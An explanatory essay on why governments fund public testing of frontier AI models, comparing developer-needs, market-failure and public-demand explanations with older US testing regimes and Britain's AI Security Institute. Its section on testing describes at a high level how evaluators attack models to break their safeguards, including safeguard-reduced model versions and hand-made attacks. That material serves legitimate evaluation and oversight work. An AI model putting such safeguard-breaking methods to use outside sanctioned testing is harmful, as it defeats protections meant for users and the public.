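# Why governments fund public testing and auditing of advanced AI systems

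## What governments pay for and how it might be explained

In public testing of advanced AI systems, governments pay to examine the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which developers and researchers call frontier models. Britain and the United States each announced a government body to test them in November 2023. Within a year, seven jurisdictions had such a body or something close to it, according to Araujo, Fort and Guest's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The UK institute opened as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US centre, a unit of the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

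Governments pay to test and audit advanced AI systems even though the companies that build frontier models already test them and could hire private firms to check the results. The reasons are as much political as technical. The main explanations attribute the funding to different groups: developers who wanted a service, officials who saw that the market would not provide it, or a worried public.

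### What a testing team does

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a private auditing industry, reports that most outside testers can only send a model questions and read the answers, as an ordinary customer can. Government teams try to negotiate more, above all pre-deployment access, in which a developer agrees to let outside testers examine a model before its release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements for such access with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), developers may supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can use these versions to check whether a model is able to answer dangerous questions that it would normally refuse.

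Even so, outside evaluators often get limited access and information and little time, which can make their results less rigorous, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Developers also worry about giving outsiders access to a valuable and possibly dangerous model. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the London defence think tank RUSI, maps the different types of access to the risks each one brings.

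*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK's AI Security Institute wrote in its first year, gives the clearest account of what happens next. The institute chose models that seemed likely to match or beat the best then available, using the amount of computing power spent on training as one rough guide. It looked for help with chemical and biological weapons or cyberattacks, the ability to act without human direction, harmful effects on users and society, and weak safeguards. It tried to design tests by working backwards from a route to harm. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, for instance, the test questions should sound like ones such a person would ask.

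The cheapest tests are automated. Testers ask the model a large set of questions, and a second model grades the answers against a rubric that specialists wrote. To test skills that take many steps, testers give the model software tools and a task, such as finding a hidden "flag" inside a target computer. Specialists may also probe the model by hand. The most laborious studies compare how well people do a task with the model's help and with older tools such as internet search.

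The institute arranged these methods in tiers, so that a surprising result in a quick test leads to a slower one. Automatic tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including time to check and write up the results. Tests with hand-made attacks and some expert probing take one to two weeks. Full expert probing, sometimes with a comparison study, can take several weeks.

A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers asked the questions badly. Testers therefore rewrite the questions, add tools, and sometimes train the model further on similar tasks and try to break its safeguards. The institute conceded that it had a long way to go before it could claim to find the most a determined user could get out of a model. Testers also need baseline scores from people or other leading models on the same tasks. This work requires staff, computing power, model access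 and security clearances, which together make up a testing body's evaluation capacity.

The team then reports its findings. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes the AI Security Institute and the companies using these findings to strengthen safeguards. Some results are also published in aggregate. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the expert effort needed to break the safeguards of two models released six months apart differed 40-fold, and that the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. These results do not certify that a system is safe. In its first year, the institute judged the science too young to support such certification.

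### Testing, auditing, standards and enforcement

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. An audit examines a developer's claims, records and safety practices, and may include testing its models. If a company announces that its new model will not help anyone build a weapon, evaluators would try to make the model help. Auditors would also ask who in the company approved the release, on what evidence, and whether a thief could copy the model. Brundage and colleagues stress the difference because a model can do harm while only the company's own staff use it, and because a safety team under pressure to meet a launch date may sign off too early. A test of the released product would probably miss both problems.

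Setting standards means writing down how testers should test or what developers should do. Enforcing the law means making developers comply and penalising those who do not. One office can do several of these things, as the European Union's AI Office does by both regulating the AI market and evaluating models. The British, American and Japanese institutes that Araujo and colleagues studied had no regulatory powers. The Japanese institute planned to draw on other institutes' tests and do no research and development itself.

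Public provision is testing or auditing that taxes fund and a public body carries out or commissions. In practice, it has mostly meant evaluation. Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessment of every kind up to December 2025 and found that comparatively little of it examined how companies govern risk. Auditing, in their full sense of the term, did not yet exist.

### Other ways to arrange the work

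A government could have frontier models tested without paying for it by leaving the job to developers, who know their models best. Brundage and colleagues see two weaknesses in this. A company may fail to foresee the risks its model poses to outsiders, and its own employees judge whether the model is safe when the company gains by releasing it soon.

Developers could instead hire private auditors, as companies hire accountants. Accounting shows that outsiders can review secret records under professional rules, but the collapses of Enron and Wirecard show what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients for most of their income. Brundage and colleagues still favour private auditing with government oversight. They doubt that most governments can recruit and keep enough specialists or match the industry's pace, and they would rather not concentrate power over AI in one institution.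 Some of them work for private testing groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which would be natural candidates for the work, so their preference calls for a little more caution than their factual claims. Public teams also have advantages. Araujo and colleagues think that government status probably helped the institutes negotiate access, since companies that refused might face stronger measures, and that it may have given them access to sensitive information from other agencies.

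A legislature could also require developers to have their systems tested, regardless of who performs the test. Such duties can be vague. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, does not specify what that means. New York's law instead requires disclosure from large developers, which must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and state with each new frontier model how far outside evaluators took part.

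The same law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, imposes a levy on frontier model developers with annual revenues above $500 million, who must pay pro rata shares of the state's cost of administering it. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm DWT's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The office that the levy will support collects incident reports and makes rules. A government could in principle use the same kind of levy to pay for a testing laboratory.

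Governments can decide separately who tests AI systems, who pays and whether developers may refuse. They could use a levy to fund a state laboratory, for example, or taxes to fund private auditors. Britain and the United States began with state testing that taxpayers funded and developers could refuse.

### Six explanations

The developer-needs explanation holds that governments fund testing because AI developers benefit from it and cannot easily supply it themselves. Customers give more weight to an outside verdict than to a company's own. Brundage and colleagues also mention that testing can provide evidence for use in court and find faults early, before they cost more. A state team can add sensitive knowledge about weapons and hostile groups that companies may not have. Developers may also benefit if voluntary cooperation with an institute reduces support for binding rules, as some critics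 worry it does. But these benefits explain the funding only if developers asked for testing or officials had developers' wants in mind. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives a general reason to expect such influence, which is that industry has more resources than the diffuse public and more interest in shaping legislation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), however, says that technology firms have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules that would keep competitors out. That history is only weak evidence against such influence here, because a free testing service is hardly a barrier to competitors.

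According to the market failure explanation, governments fund testing because private firms would do too little of it or do it unreliably. A developer weighs the cost of a test against its own possible losses, but much of the harm from a bad model may fall on other people. Araujo and colleagues write that safety evaluation took off inside companies and a few nonprofit groups in late 2022 and early 2023, and they argue that independent evaluators alone would have struggled to keep up with the industry. Markets can fail for decades without a government response, so this explanation is correct only if officials noticed the gap and paid for testing because of it.

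According to the public demand explanation, governments fund testing because voters and organised groups pressed for it. *Law Proofing the Future* describes public anxiety about AI feeding calls for legislation. A minister who expects public alarm may also act before any campaign has formed. That version is plausible but hard to disprove, because it doesn't require any visible demand. Supporters of this explanation also have to show how a mild concern shared by millions of people turned into enough pressure to influence a government.

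Three rival explanations need no push from developers, economists or voters:

- **National security.** Governments may want to know for their own purposes what a model could do in the hands of hostile states or criminals. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the US centre's announcement of its May 2026 agreements, puts that purpose in its title.
- **Imitation.** Governments may copy one another. A profile in TIME describes the United States, Singapore and Japan as emulating the British body.
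- **Officials and experts.** A few well-placed people may have persuaded governments to act. The same profile credits Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who held several government roles, with helping to design the British taskforce that became the institute.

### Good reasons and actual causes

The reasons that justify a policy may not explain why a government adopted it. In the United States, for example, the Air Commerce Act of 1926 made some aircraft certification compulsory. Protecting passengers is an excellent reason for such a law, but according to a history that Brundage and colleagues quote, its champions were industry leaders who believed that the aeroplane could not reach its "full commercial potential" without federal action on safety. Congress may have had other motives too, but anyone who inferred the law's cause from its most obvious benefit would have overlooked the industry's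 role in promoting it.

The same mistake is easy to make with AI. The UK institute lists several benefits of independent testing, including a check on companies' claims, better safeguards and a government that knows what to expect. Each benefit could be real without having influenced the decisions made in 2023.

### Four tests

The simplest test of an explanation is timing, because a cause must come before its effect. Britain announced its taskforce in April 2023, so a campaign that began that summer could not have led to the announcement, though it might help explain why the taskforce became a lasting institute. Governments may keep a body for different reasons than they founded it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts two shifts in the UK institute's mandate within 15 months, from broad AI safety towards national security. In the United States, the centre renegotiated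 its earlier partnerships with developers to fit new directives from the commerce secretary.

Another way to test an explanation is to look at who asked for public testing and when, which letters, consultation responses, lobbying records and speeches can show. It matters whether a developer proposed an arrangement or only consented to it. A developer's signature on an access agreement is good evidence that it consented, but not that it asked for the arrangement.

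The money is informative in two ways: how much a government paid, and whether it sent developers the bill.

A testing body's design includes its legal basis, whether testing is voluntary or compulsory, whether the results stay secret, and whether the testers can block a release. A body that exists to serve developers should look different from one that exists to restrain them. Ministers set up the UK institute without legislation, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that no mechanism requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a developer declines to provide a model before release.

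On each test the main explanations predict roughly the following.

| Test | Developer needs | Market failure | Public demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Developers meet a problem they cannot solve alone, and funding follows | Officials identify a gap in private testing, and funding follows | Public concern or campaigning rises, and funding follows |
| Who asked | Developers and their trade bodies | Officials, economists, independent testers, insurers and buyers of AI | Voters, campaign groups and the politicians who answer to them |
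| How much was paid | Enough for the service developers want, from taxes | Enough to fill the gap, from taxes or a levy | Sums that rise and fall with public concern, preferably at developers' expense |
| Voluntary or compulsory | Voluntary | Compulsory, since careless firms would opt out | Compulsory |
| Secret or published | Details go to the developer, which controls what customers see | Published, apart from dangerous details, so that buyers and insurers can use them | Published in a form that lay people can follow |
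| Power to block a release | None | Some, or a link to a regulator that has it | Yes |

Several of these predictions overlap. Compulsory testing, published results and a power to block releases fit both market failure and public demand, so a body with all three would not show which explanation is right. It would count against the developer-needs explanation, at least in its simple form. Of the three main explanations, developer needs best fits a voluntary body that keeps its findings private, but a security service or officials in a hurry might well build the same thing. Araujo and colleagues suggest that the first institutes avoided bureaucratic burdens and political complications by doing without regulatory powers, which would be reason enough for a weak design whatever the motive for founding them.

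The timing of funding does little to distinguish between explanations when a single event is consistent with all of them. One startling new model can alarm the public, expose the limits of private testing and leave developers wanting help, all within a few months. The size of a budget is probably the weakest evidence, since a small sum may reflect a narrow service, a modest gap in the market or a gesture to voters. The source of the money is better evidence, because a levy that developers opposed would be hard to reconcile with the idea that the body exists to serve them.

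The best way to tell the explanations apart is to find out who asked for public testing, but private conversations leave few records. The wording of a request can also mislead, because both companies and campaigners can borrow the language of market failure. Developers' conduct after an institute is founded offers a little more evidence, since we would expect developers who needed the service to hand over their models willingly. Araujo and colleagues mention press reports that some companies had not done so for the UK institute, though the institute denied the reports. Even if the reports were right, a company could want public testing in general and still object to a particular test.

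### What researchers have studied

Published research covers what these bodies do more fully than where they came from. Araujo and colleagues compared the British, American and Japanese institutes, which they called a "first wave", with each other and with similar bodies in the EU, Canada, France and Singapore. All three were technical government institutions with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI. Each did some mix of research, standards work and international cooperation, and evaluation was part of all this work. But their progress differed, and by October 2024 only the UK institute had published significant work on concrete evaluations.

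The study explicitly sets aside the question of why the institutes emerged, but it records some facts that bear on the answer. The British process that led to the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 heavily influenced all three institutes, which lends some support to the imitation explanation for the United States and Japan. The British and American institutes also worked closely with leading companies. This fits the developer-needs explanation, but any team that relies on voluntary access would have to work closely with companies, whatever the reason for its founding.

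Other comparisons have a similar emphasis. CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network* lists the institutes' start dates, roles, partners and funding. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) collects the functions that participants in an expert workshop thought the institutes could perform. A more recent index, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, scores countries on criteria such as whether they have a national AI safety research institution and dedicated public funding for the research.

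Little of this work tests competing explanations against each other, and statistics would be of limited use in doing so. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) lists ten initial members of the international network of institutes, counting the EU as one. Several of them borrowed from the British model. Because the ten cases influenced one another, they provide much less information than ten independent decisions would. Most of the usable evidence is in the records of particular decisions, which show who wrote to whom, what information ministers had, and what they agreed to pay.

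## How public testing began in older industries

Historians have already worked through records of this kind for several older industries. Five American cases are useful: meat inspection, the National Bureau of Standards, drug review, car crash tests, and Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers set up without the government. The cases differ a good deal in who asked for testing, what events came just before, who paid, and what the tester could forbid.

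### Meat inspection and the export trade

In the 1880s a few Chicago meatpackers, including Armour and Swift, slaughtered cattle on a huge scale and sent the beef east in refrigerated railway cars. Local butchers lost customers to this cheap beef. They joined cattlemen, who thought the packers held down livestock prices, and together they claimed that Chicago beef was unsafe and lobbied for inspection. In *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection*, the economic historian Gary Libecap (1991) ties the Meat Inspection Act of 1891 closely to the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890. Both laws partly reflected small producers' fear of the Chicago packers.

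American meatpackers came to want government inspection to protect their exports. Between 1879 and 1881, Germany and other European countries banned American pork, citing hog cholera and trichinosis, a disease people catch from worms in undercooked meat. American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million the next year (Newman, 2024, *Playing the Defense*). The packers hesitated at first because asking for inspection might look like an admission that their meat was bad. In 1884 their lobbyist proposed a voluntary inspection scheme for exports, funded by the packers. Congress instead created the Bureau of Animal Industry to control livestock diseases, and the bans stayed in place. By the end of the decade, the packers wanted taxpayers to fund inspection.

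Meatpackers got federal inspection in two steps. A law of August 1890 covered salted pork and live animals for export, and a lobbyist for Armour persuaded Congress to let inspectors work in Chicago instead of at the ports. Germany and other countries objected that the law left out carcasses, so in March 1891 Congress required inspection before and after slaughter for exports and offered it for meat sold across state lines. Taxpayers paid for the inspections. Inspectors could condemn diseased animals, which cost the packers money, and the packers secretly sold some of the condemned meat at home. But most of the foreign bans ended, though not Germany's, and by 1900 exports had recovered to $114 million.

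Libecap argues that trade and competition shaped inspection more than danger to American consumers did. In the 1992 version of the paper, he found no evidence of a major health problem among Americans who ate domestic beef. The charges of disease mattered because they made foreign competitors' complaints more believable. Cafe Hayek, a blog hostile to regulation, quotes the 1992 finding in *If Only We Could Be Protected From the Disease of Rent-Seeking* (2016).

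Olmstead and Rhode (2017), in *The Origins of Economic Regulation in the United States*, argue instead that the Bureau of Animal Industry supplied a public good, because keeping one herd free of contagious disease also protects the neighbours' herds. They find little evidence that industry captured the bureau. They also emphasize the role of a few veterinary scientists, above all Daniel Salmon, who lobbied for the law and became the bureau's first head. Their case is strongest for controlling disease on farms and weaker for a government stamp on exported pork, which mainly helped pork sellers. The two sides may not disagree much, since Libecap (1998), in *The Great Depression and the Regulating State*, describes food inspection both as a way to promote demand and as an answer to public goods problems.

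In February 1906, Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel about Chicago packing-house workers. Sinclair wanted to expose their working conditions, but the spoiled meat disturbed readers more. Meat sales fell, President Theodore Roosevelt sent investigators to Chicago, and in June Congress passed a much stronger Meat Inspection Act. In *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, Law and Libecap (2006) call the act the direct result of Sinclair's work. But federal inspection was already 15 years old by then, so public outrage can explain why Congress made it compulsory for meat sold between states and added sanitation rules, but not why the government began inspecting meat.

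The packers also had a large influence on who paid for inspection. A bill by Senator Albert Beveridge, which the Senate passed in May, would have charged them for it. Their allies on the House agriculture committee drafted another that returned the cost to taxpayers. Thomas Wilson, who represented the packers at the hearings, had no objection to any number of inspectors "provided we do not have to pay for them." The Senate eventually accepted taxpayer funding. Newman concludes that the act favoured the big packers, since smaller firms could less easily afford to meet the sanitary rules and often had to do without an inspector. Newman is a fellow of the Mises Institute, a free-market think tank, and is quick to assume that reformers wanted jobs and fame, but the testimony about payment doesn't depend on that assumption.

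### A laboratory that industry asked for

Congress founded the National Bureau of Standards in 1901 because American measurement lagged behind that of Britain and Germany, not in response to a scandal. The bureau, now called NIST, describes that lag as a major challenge to the country's industrial competitiveness at the time. An office of weights and measures already existed, but it had few employees, and some people disliked the federal government imposing standards on industry. The Commerce Department later set up its AI testing centre within NIST.

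Leading scientists and industrialists pressed for something better, mainly, according to NIST, to meet the needs of electrical instrument makers and manufacturers. A company that sold meters needed a way to show that its ampere matched everyone else's. In 1900 the Treasury secretary, Lyman Gage, proposed a laboratory and brought in Samuel Stratton, a physicist at the University of Chicago, as inspector of standards. Stratton then became the bureau's first director. NIST's official history records nationwide endorsement of the plan, though an agency's history of itself may well exaggerate the welcome it received. There were also examples abroad, as Germany had founded its national laboratory in 1887 and Britain followed in 1900.

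Taxpayers paid for the bureau's building and staff, and the founding act required it to charge private customers a reasonable fee for each test. The bureau had no power to forbid anything, so a manufacturer could go on selling inaccurate instruments, at least until a customer sent one in for testing.

Of the five cases, this one fits the developer-needs explanation most closely. It also involves a market failure. A measurement standard is most valuable when everyone shares it, and a company that paid for one alone would be helping its competitors.

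### How the drug regulator gained its power

Congress passed the Pure Food and Drugs Act in the same month as the second meat law. Law and Libecap use it to test three explanations similar to those raised by public testing of AI. Buyers could not detect adulterated food or medicine, so the market may have failed. Producers may have wanted a law that hurt their rivals, an idea that draws heavily on George Stigler's theory that industries obtain regulation for their own benefit. Or ambitious officials and sensational journalists may have stirred up the public.

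They find some truth in all three. Women's clubs and public health officials wanted honest labels. State laws were often useless because only about half of them assigned enforcement to an agency. National firms wanted one federal rule in place of many state ones, and a Chicago wholesaler told the Senate that merchants there had been clamouring for a national law for ten years. But producers also blocked each other, and bill after bill failed. Makers of cream-of-tartar baking powder wanted rules that would hurt makers of cheaper, alum-based powder, and distillers of straight whiskey wanted rules that would hurt makers of blends.

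Harvey Wiley, chief of the Bureau of Chemistry in the Agriculture Department, spoke to women's clubs and tested food preservatives on volunteers from the department's staff. In autumn 1905, *Collier's* magazine ran a series by Samuel Hopkins Adams on the alcohol and opiates in patent medicines. Wiley's bureau gave reformers chemical analyses, and Congress received many petitions. In Law and Libecap's voting data, 32 per cent of senators voted in 1903 to consider a similar bill, and 71 per cent voted for the new one on 21 February 1906. The comparison is rough because the 1903 vote was not on whether to pass the bill. *The Jungle* came out as a book in the same month as the second vote, so the *Collier's* articles are more likely to have influenced the Senate.

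The 1906 law let officials seize mislabelled products and prosecute the sellers, but it did not let them block a medicine before it went on sale. Congress gave them that power in 1938, a year after a company sold a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide without testing whether it was poisonous. The medicine killed more than 100 people. The new law required makers to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a drug was safe, and let the agency block its sale. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects in Europe and Australia, Congress also required makers to show that a drug worked, and banned its sale until the agency had actively approved it.

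In both years the disaster revived an earlier proposal. FDA officials had wanted a stronger law since 1933. Senator Estes Kefauver had been working on drug legislation since 1959, mostly out of concern about prices, and his bill was in trouble when the thalidomide story broke. Public alarm won the votes to pass the laws and pressed Congress to act quickly, but it had much less effect on what the laws contained.

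In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that Congress kept giving the FDA more power mainly because of the agency's reputation. During the 1940s and 1950s, FDA officials worked out procedures for judging new drugs. Frances Kelsey, an official at the agency, then refused to approve thalidomide for sale in the United States. By 1962 the agency could point to a disaster it had prevented and had working methods that new rules could build on. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette (*Peering into gearworks of FDA*, 2010) that ordinary people found the reputation convincing because they believed the agency had kept them safe.

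In Carpenter's view, reputation also limited the agency. Officials whose authority depends on being right have reason to worry more about approving a harmful drug than about delaying a good one, because the public is less likely to notice the delay. Reason's review, *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, took the book to show regulators entrenching and extending their own power, while *Drug Kingpin*, in Issues in Science and Technology, admired the history but found it less useful for understanding what motivates regulators. Carpenter explains the agency's growth more convincingly than its origin, since an agency usually has to exist before it can earn a reputation. Wiley's bureau, though, had made its name studying adulterated food well before 1906.

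Drug review also divides costs differently from the other cases. Companies pay for the laboratory work and clinical trials, and the state examines the results. In today's terms, the FDA is more an auditor than an evaluator. Taxpayers paid for that examination for more than the first half-century of drug review.

### Crash tests and the insurers' laboratory

Public crash testing of cars grew out of legislation rather than a single disaster. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) helped bring about a 1966 federal law that let the government set minimum safety standards for cars. In 1972 Congress asked the Transportation Department to find a way to tell buyers how well different cars protected people in a crash. The department's road safety agency, led by Joan Claybrook, who had worked with Nader, launched its New Car Assessment Program in 1978 and crashed the first cars in 1979. It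 drove them into a barrier at 35 miles per hour, five more than the legal standard required, and published the results.

The agency buys the cars from dealers with public money, so manufacturers cannot send a specially prepared one. A car that scores poorly can still be sold if it meets the minimum standards, so the program relies on buyers to avoid it. Manufacturers had crash-tested their own cars for years before the program began, but buyers could not compare one company's private tests with another's, and a company whose cars did badly was unlikely to advertise the results.

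Insurers could have paid for crash testing, and later some did. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, began publishing its own crash ratings in 1995. Insurers had good reason to fund this work, since they pay for many of the injuries and repairs that crashes cause.

Fire insurers had followed the same reasoning a century earlier. In 1893 Chicago held a World's Fair with electric lighting on a scale few people had seen, and its insurers were nervous about the wiring. William Merrill, a young electrical engineer from Boston, came to inspect it. The next year, with money from insurers, he opened the small laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. It tested whether electrical products were likely to start fires, and manufacturers later paid it for testing and for the right to use its label.

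The laboratory had no legal power to ban a product, but an insurer could charge more for a building with untested wiring or refuse to cover it, and many local authorities eventually wrote the laboratory's approval into their electrical codes. The market had a serious problem because buyers could not judge the wiring and a fire could spread to the neighbours. Private firms were able to do much to solve it because a small number of insurers would bear much of the loss, whereas no such group would bear the losses from patent medicines.

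### When industry gets the bill

Several of these arrangements later got new sources of funding, while the testing went on much as before. In 1992, after patients' groups and companies complained about slow reviews, Congress let the FDA charge companies a fee for reviewing their drugs. Drug companies had resisted earlier proposals for fees that would only replace tax money, but they accepted fees that would pay for extra reviewers and came with target dates for the agency's decisions. Fees now cover about two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs, and the agency negotiates their terms with industry every five years.

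A 1990 law required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects reactors, to recover roughly its whole budget from the companies it regulates. By contrast, under a 1948 law, taxpayers pay for ordinary meat inspection, and plants pay only when inspectors work overtime. Meat is not obviously more of a public concern than nuclear power, but the packers fought in 1906 to avoid paying for inspection and won, and the arrangement lasted.

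The need for testing therefore does not determine who pays for it. A fee paid by the industry also does not show that the testers are there to restrain it. Drug companies, for example, agreed to pay because they wanted quicker answers, as customers might.

### When public bodies do the work themselves

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) made a more systematic comparison in *Public vs Private Bodies* to work out which AI audits governments should carry out themselves. They studied nine auditing regimes in industries that governments class as critical infrastructure, favouring industries with rapid innovation, and examined one typical product or security system from each. Eight of the regimes were American, including those for aircraft certification, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. The ninth was the European Union's oversight of large online platforms.

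For each regime, the researchers asked who developed the audit, who collected the evidence and who judged it. They then rated the industry's circumstances as high, medium or low, using rough proxies where they had no direct measure. For example, they used the invasiveness of the test procedure as a proxy for the cost of checking a company's claims, and the length of the international standards and the share still in draft as a proxy for uncertainty about risk.

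Public bodies did more of the testing and auditing where the possible harm to outsiders was large, the risk was uncertain, verification was expensive and the information was sensitive. Stein and colleagues call this combination criticality. Public bodies also did more in concentrated markets, which have fewer firms to inspect. In aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies take part in every stage. For radio devices, which are numerous and fairly harmless, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government checks the auditors. Staffing follows a similar pattern. The researchers estimate that about 1,800 people do this work at the American aviation regulator, compared with fewer than 30 government staff for company accounts.

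The finding is a weak explanation of why public testing exists, and the paper does not present it as one. The paper states that it establishes no causal link and that the regimes also depended on politics and on which departments happened to have the skills already. The scores describe conditions around 2024, decades after most of the regimes began. A regulator that has inspected an industry for 50 years may itself have made the inspections more invasive and the standards longer.

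The study's figures are also consistent with the idea that public demand may lead public bodies to get involved. The study measured public attention by counting news results for each industry's risks. The three industries that scored high on attention (nuclear cybersecurity, medical software and online platforms) are all among the four where public bodies do the most. Criticality doesn't explain online platforms well. They score slightly below power grid cybersecurity on the four factors combined, yet public bodies are more involved in auditing them, and they had the most news coverage of the nine industries. With nine cases and such crude measures, neither pattern proves much.

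Some of the older precedents fit the finding better than others. Drug review fits well, since the harm can be terrible and checking a company's claims takes long trials. The Bureau of Standards does not, because badly calibrated meters seldom endangered outsiders. Faulty wiring did endanger them, but it was insurers who tested it. If Libecap is right about beef, Congress began paying for meat inspection when the danger at home was modest and the loss of foreign customers was large.

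Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies, or auditors they appoint, run AI tests that involve grave risks, sensitive information or examining a model's inner workings. Under public supervision, private auditors could examine companies' governance and security and run simpler question-and-answer tests. The researchers estimate that a country the size of the United States might need hundreds of public staff, and suggest paying for the work with a mix of taxes and industry fees.

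### Which explanation fits

In the table below, "producer needs" is the older industries' version of the developer-needs explanation. The judgements are rough and depend on which decision is being explained.

| Precedent | Best fit | What else fits |
|---|---|---|
| Meat inspection, 1891 | Producer needs | Market failure; officials and experts |
| Meat inspection, 1906 | Public demand | Producer needs; market failure |
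| National Bureau of Standards, 1901 | Producer needs | Market failure; imitation; officials and experts |
| Drug law, 1906 | Public demand | Producer needs; market failure; officials and experts |
| Drug review, 1938 and 1962 | Officials and experts | Public demand; market failure |
| Crash tests, late 1970s | Market failure | Public demand; officials and experts |
| Underwriters Laboratories, 1894 | Market failure, with insurers acting in place of the state | Producer needs |

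The 1938 and 1962 laws are the hardest to attribute mainly to officials or to public demand. Officials come first here because they had already asked for much of the 1938 law and had developed many of the methods behind the 1962 one. But without the deaths and birth defects, Congress might have done nothing for years, so someone who cares mostly about when the laws passed would put public demand first.

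At least three explanations have some support in every row where the government did the testing. Market failure appears in all of them, so it does little to explain why Congress acted in one year and not another, and the electrical laboratory shows that market failure doesn't always lead to government involvement. National security played no obvious part in any of the five cases, so the older industries offer almost no guidance on that explanation.

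## Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce created mainly to promote the development and use of AI. In April 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* lists its aims as "sovereign" national capability and broad adoption of safe and reliable AI. The money would go to infrastructure and AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers also promised safety, largely so that people and businesses would trust the systems enough to use them.

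By June the emphasis had moved toward safety research. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* announced that Hogarth, a technology investor, would chair the taskforce and that safety research would be a key focus in the months before an international summit on AI safety. AI companies had by then promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models. In September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. It still had only 14 researchers, according to an answer the science department gave to Parliament, which Parallel Parliament reproduces.

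Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023 and launched it on 2 November, at the end of the Bletchley Park summit. The taskforce's research team became the core of the institute, while the work on adoption stayed with civil servants in the department. Viscount Camrose, a minister, soon admitted to a UK Parliament committee that the tone of the government's March 2023 AI white paper had stressed innovation "perhaps at the expense of safety". In April ministers had intended much of the £100 million for infrastructure and procurement, but in October Sunak described it as more funding for AI safety than any other country had provided.

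### The reasons ministers gave

The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), makes a fairly complete market failure argument. Developers did their own safety research, but without a common standard. Only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, most tests took place inside the leading companies, and nobody outside could verify the results. A government team would be independent of commercial pressure. Ministers also wanted to understand the technology before writing rules for it.

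Their other main argument, about national security, was that only governments could run tests that depend on very sensitive knowledge. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Donelan (2023) added that such tests could have legal consequences for private testers. For example, a company that compiled detailed questions about making a nerve agent might well want legal advice first.

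In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that the only people testing AI for safety were the organisations developing it, and that they were competing to build the best models fastest. He argued that "we should not rely on them marking their own homework". But he also declined to "rush to regulate", saying that Britain believed in innovation and could not yet write sensible laws for something it did not fully understand. Unlike the speech, the founding paper published a week later acknowledged a few outside evaluators.

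The institute could therefore test only the models that companies chose to submit. It would have no regulatory powers and no responsibility for decisions to release a model. An academic quoted by the Science Media Centre objected that Sunak had said firms should not mark their own work but then seemed content to let them continue. The criticism is fair with respect to the institute's powers, although an outside check on some models is still more than existed before.

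Ministers also hoped for commercial benefits. They expected safer AI to spread faster through the economy, and Sunak predicted that leadership in safety would attract jobs and investment. Ministers also promised that the institute would complement rather than compete with Britain's private AI assurance firms.

### Who pressed for a testing body

A New York Times profile, which The Indian Express carried in May 2026, traces the institute to a Downing Street meeting between Sunak and the heads of three AI developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them saying that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected, with serious consequences for government, jobs and national security. The meeting took place in May 2023, a month after the £100 million announcement, so it can help explain why the taskforce turned towards safety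 but not why it was set up.

Sunak remembered a warning rather than a request for a testing service. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* includes supportive statements from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the trade body techUK. Amodei came closest to asking for such a body when he called government capacity to measure AI models "critical" to managing their risks. But governments collect statements like these for press releases after they have made a decision, so they are evidence of little more than the companies' consent.

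Researchers had some visible influence. Sunak quoted the one-sentence statement of May 2023 in which hundreds of AI experts said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He added that leaders had to act when the biggest developers gave similar warnings. However, the statement did not ask for a state laboratory.

Campaigners and voters appear much less in the records of the decision. Sunak promised his audience "peace of mind" three times in the speech, so he clearly expected some people to be worried. But he cited no polls or campaigns, and he told people not to lose sleep over the more extreme risks.

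### The case for expert influence

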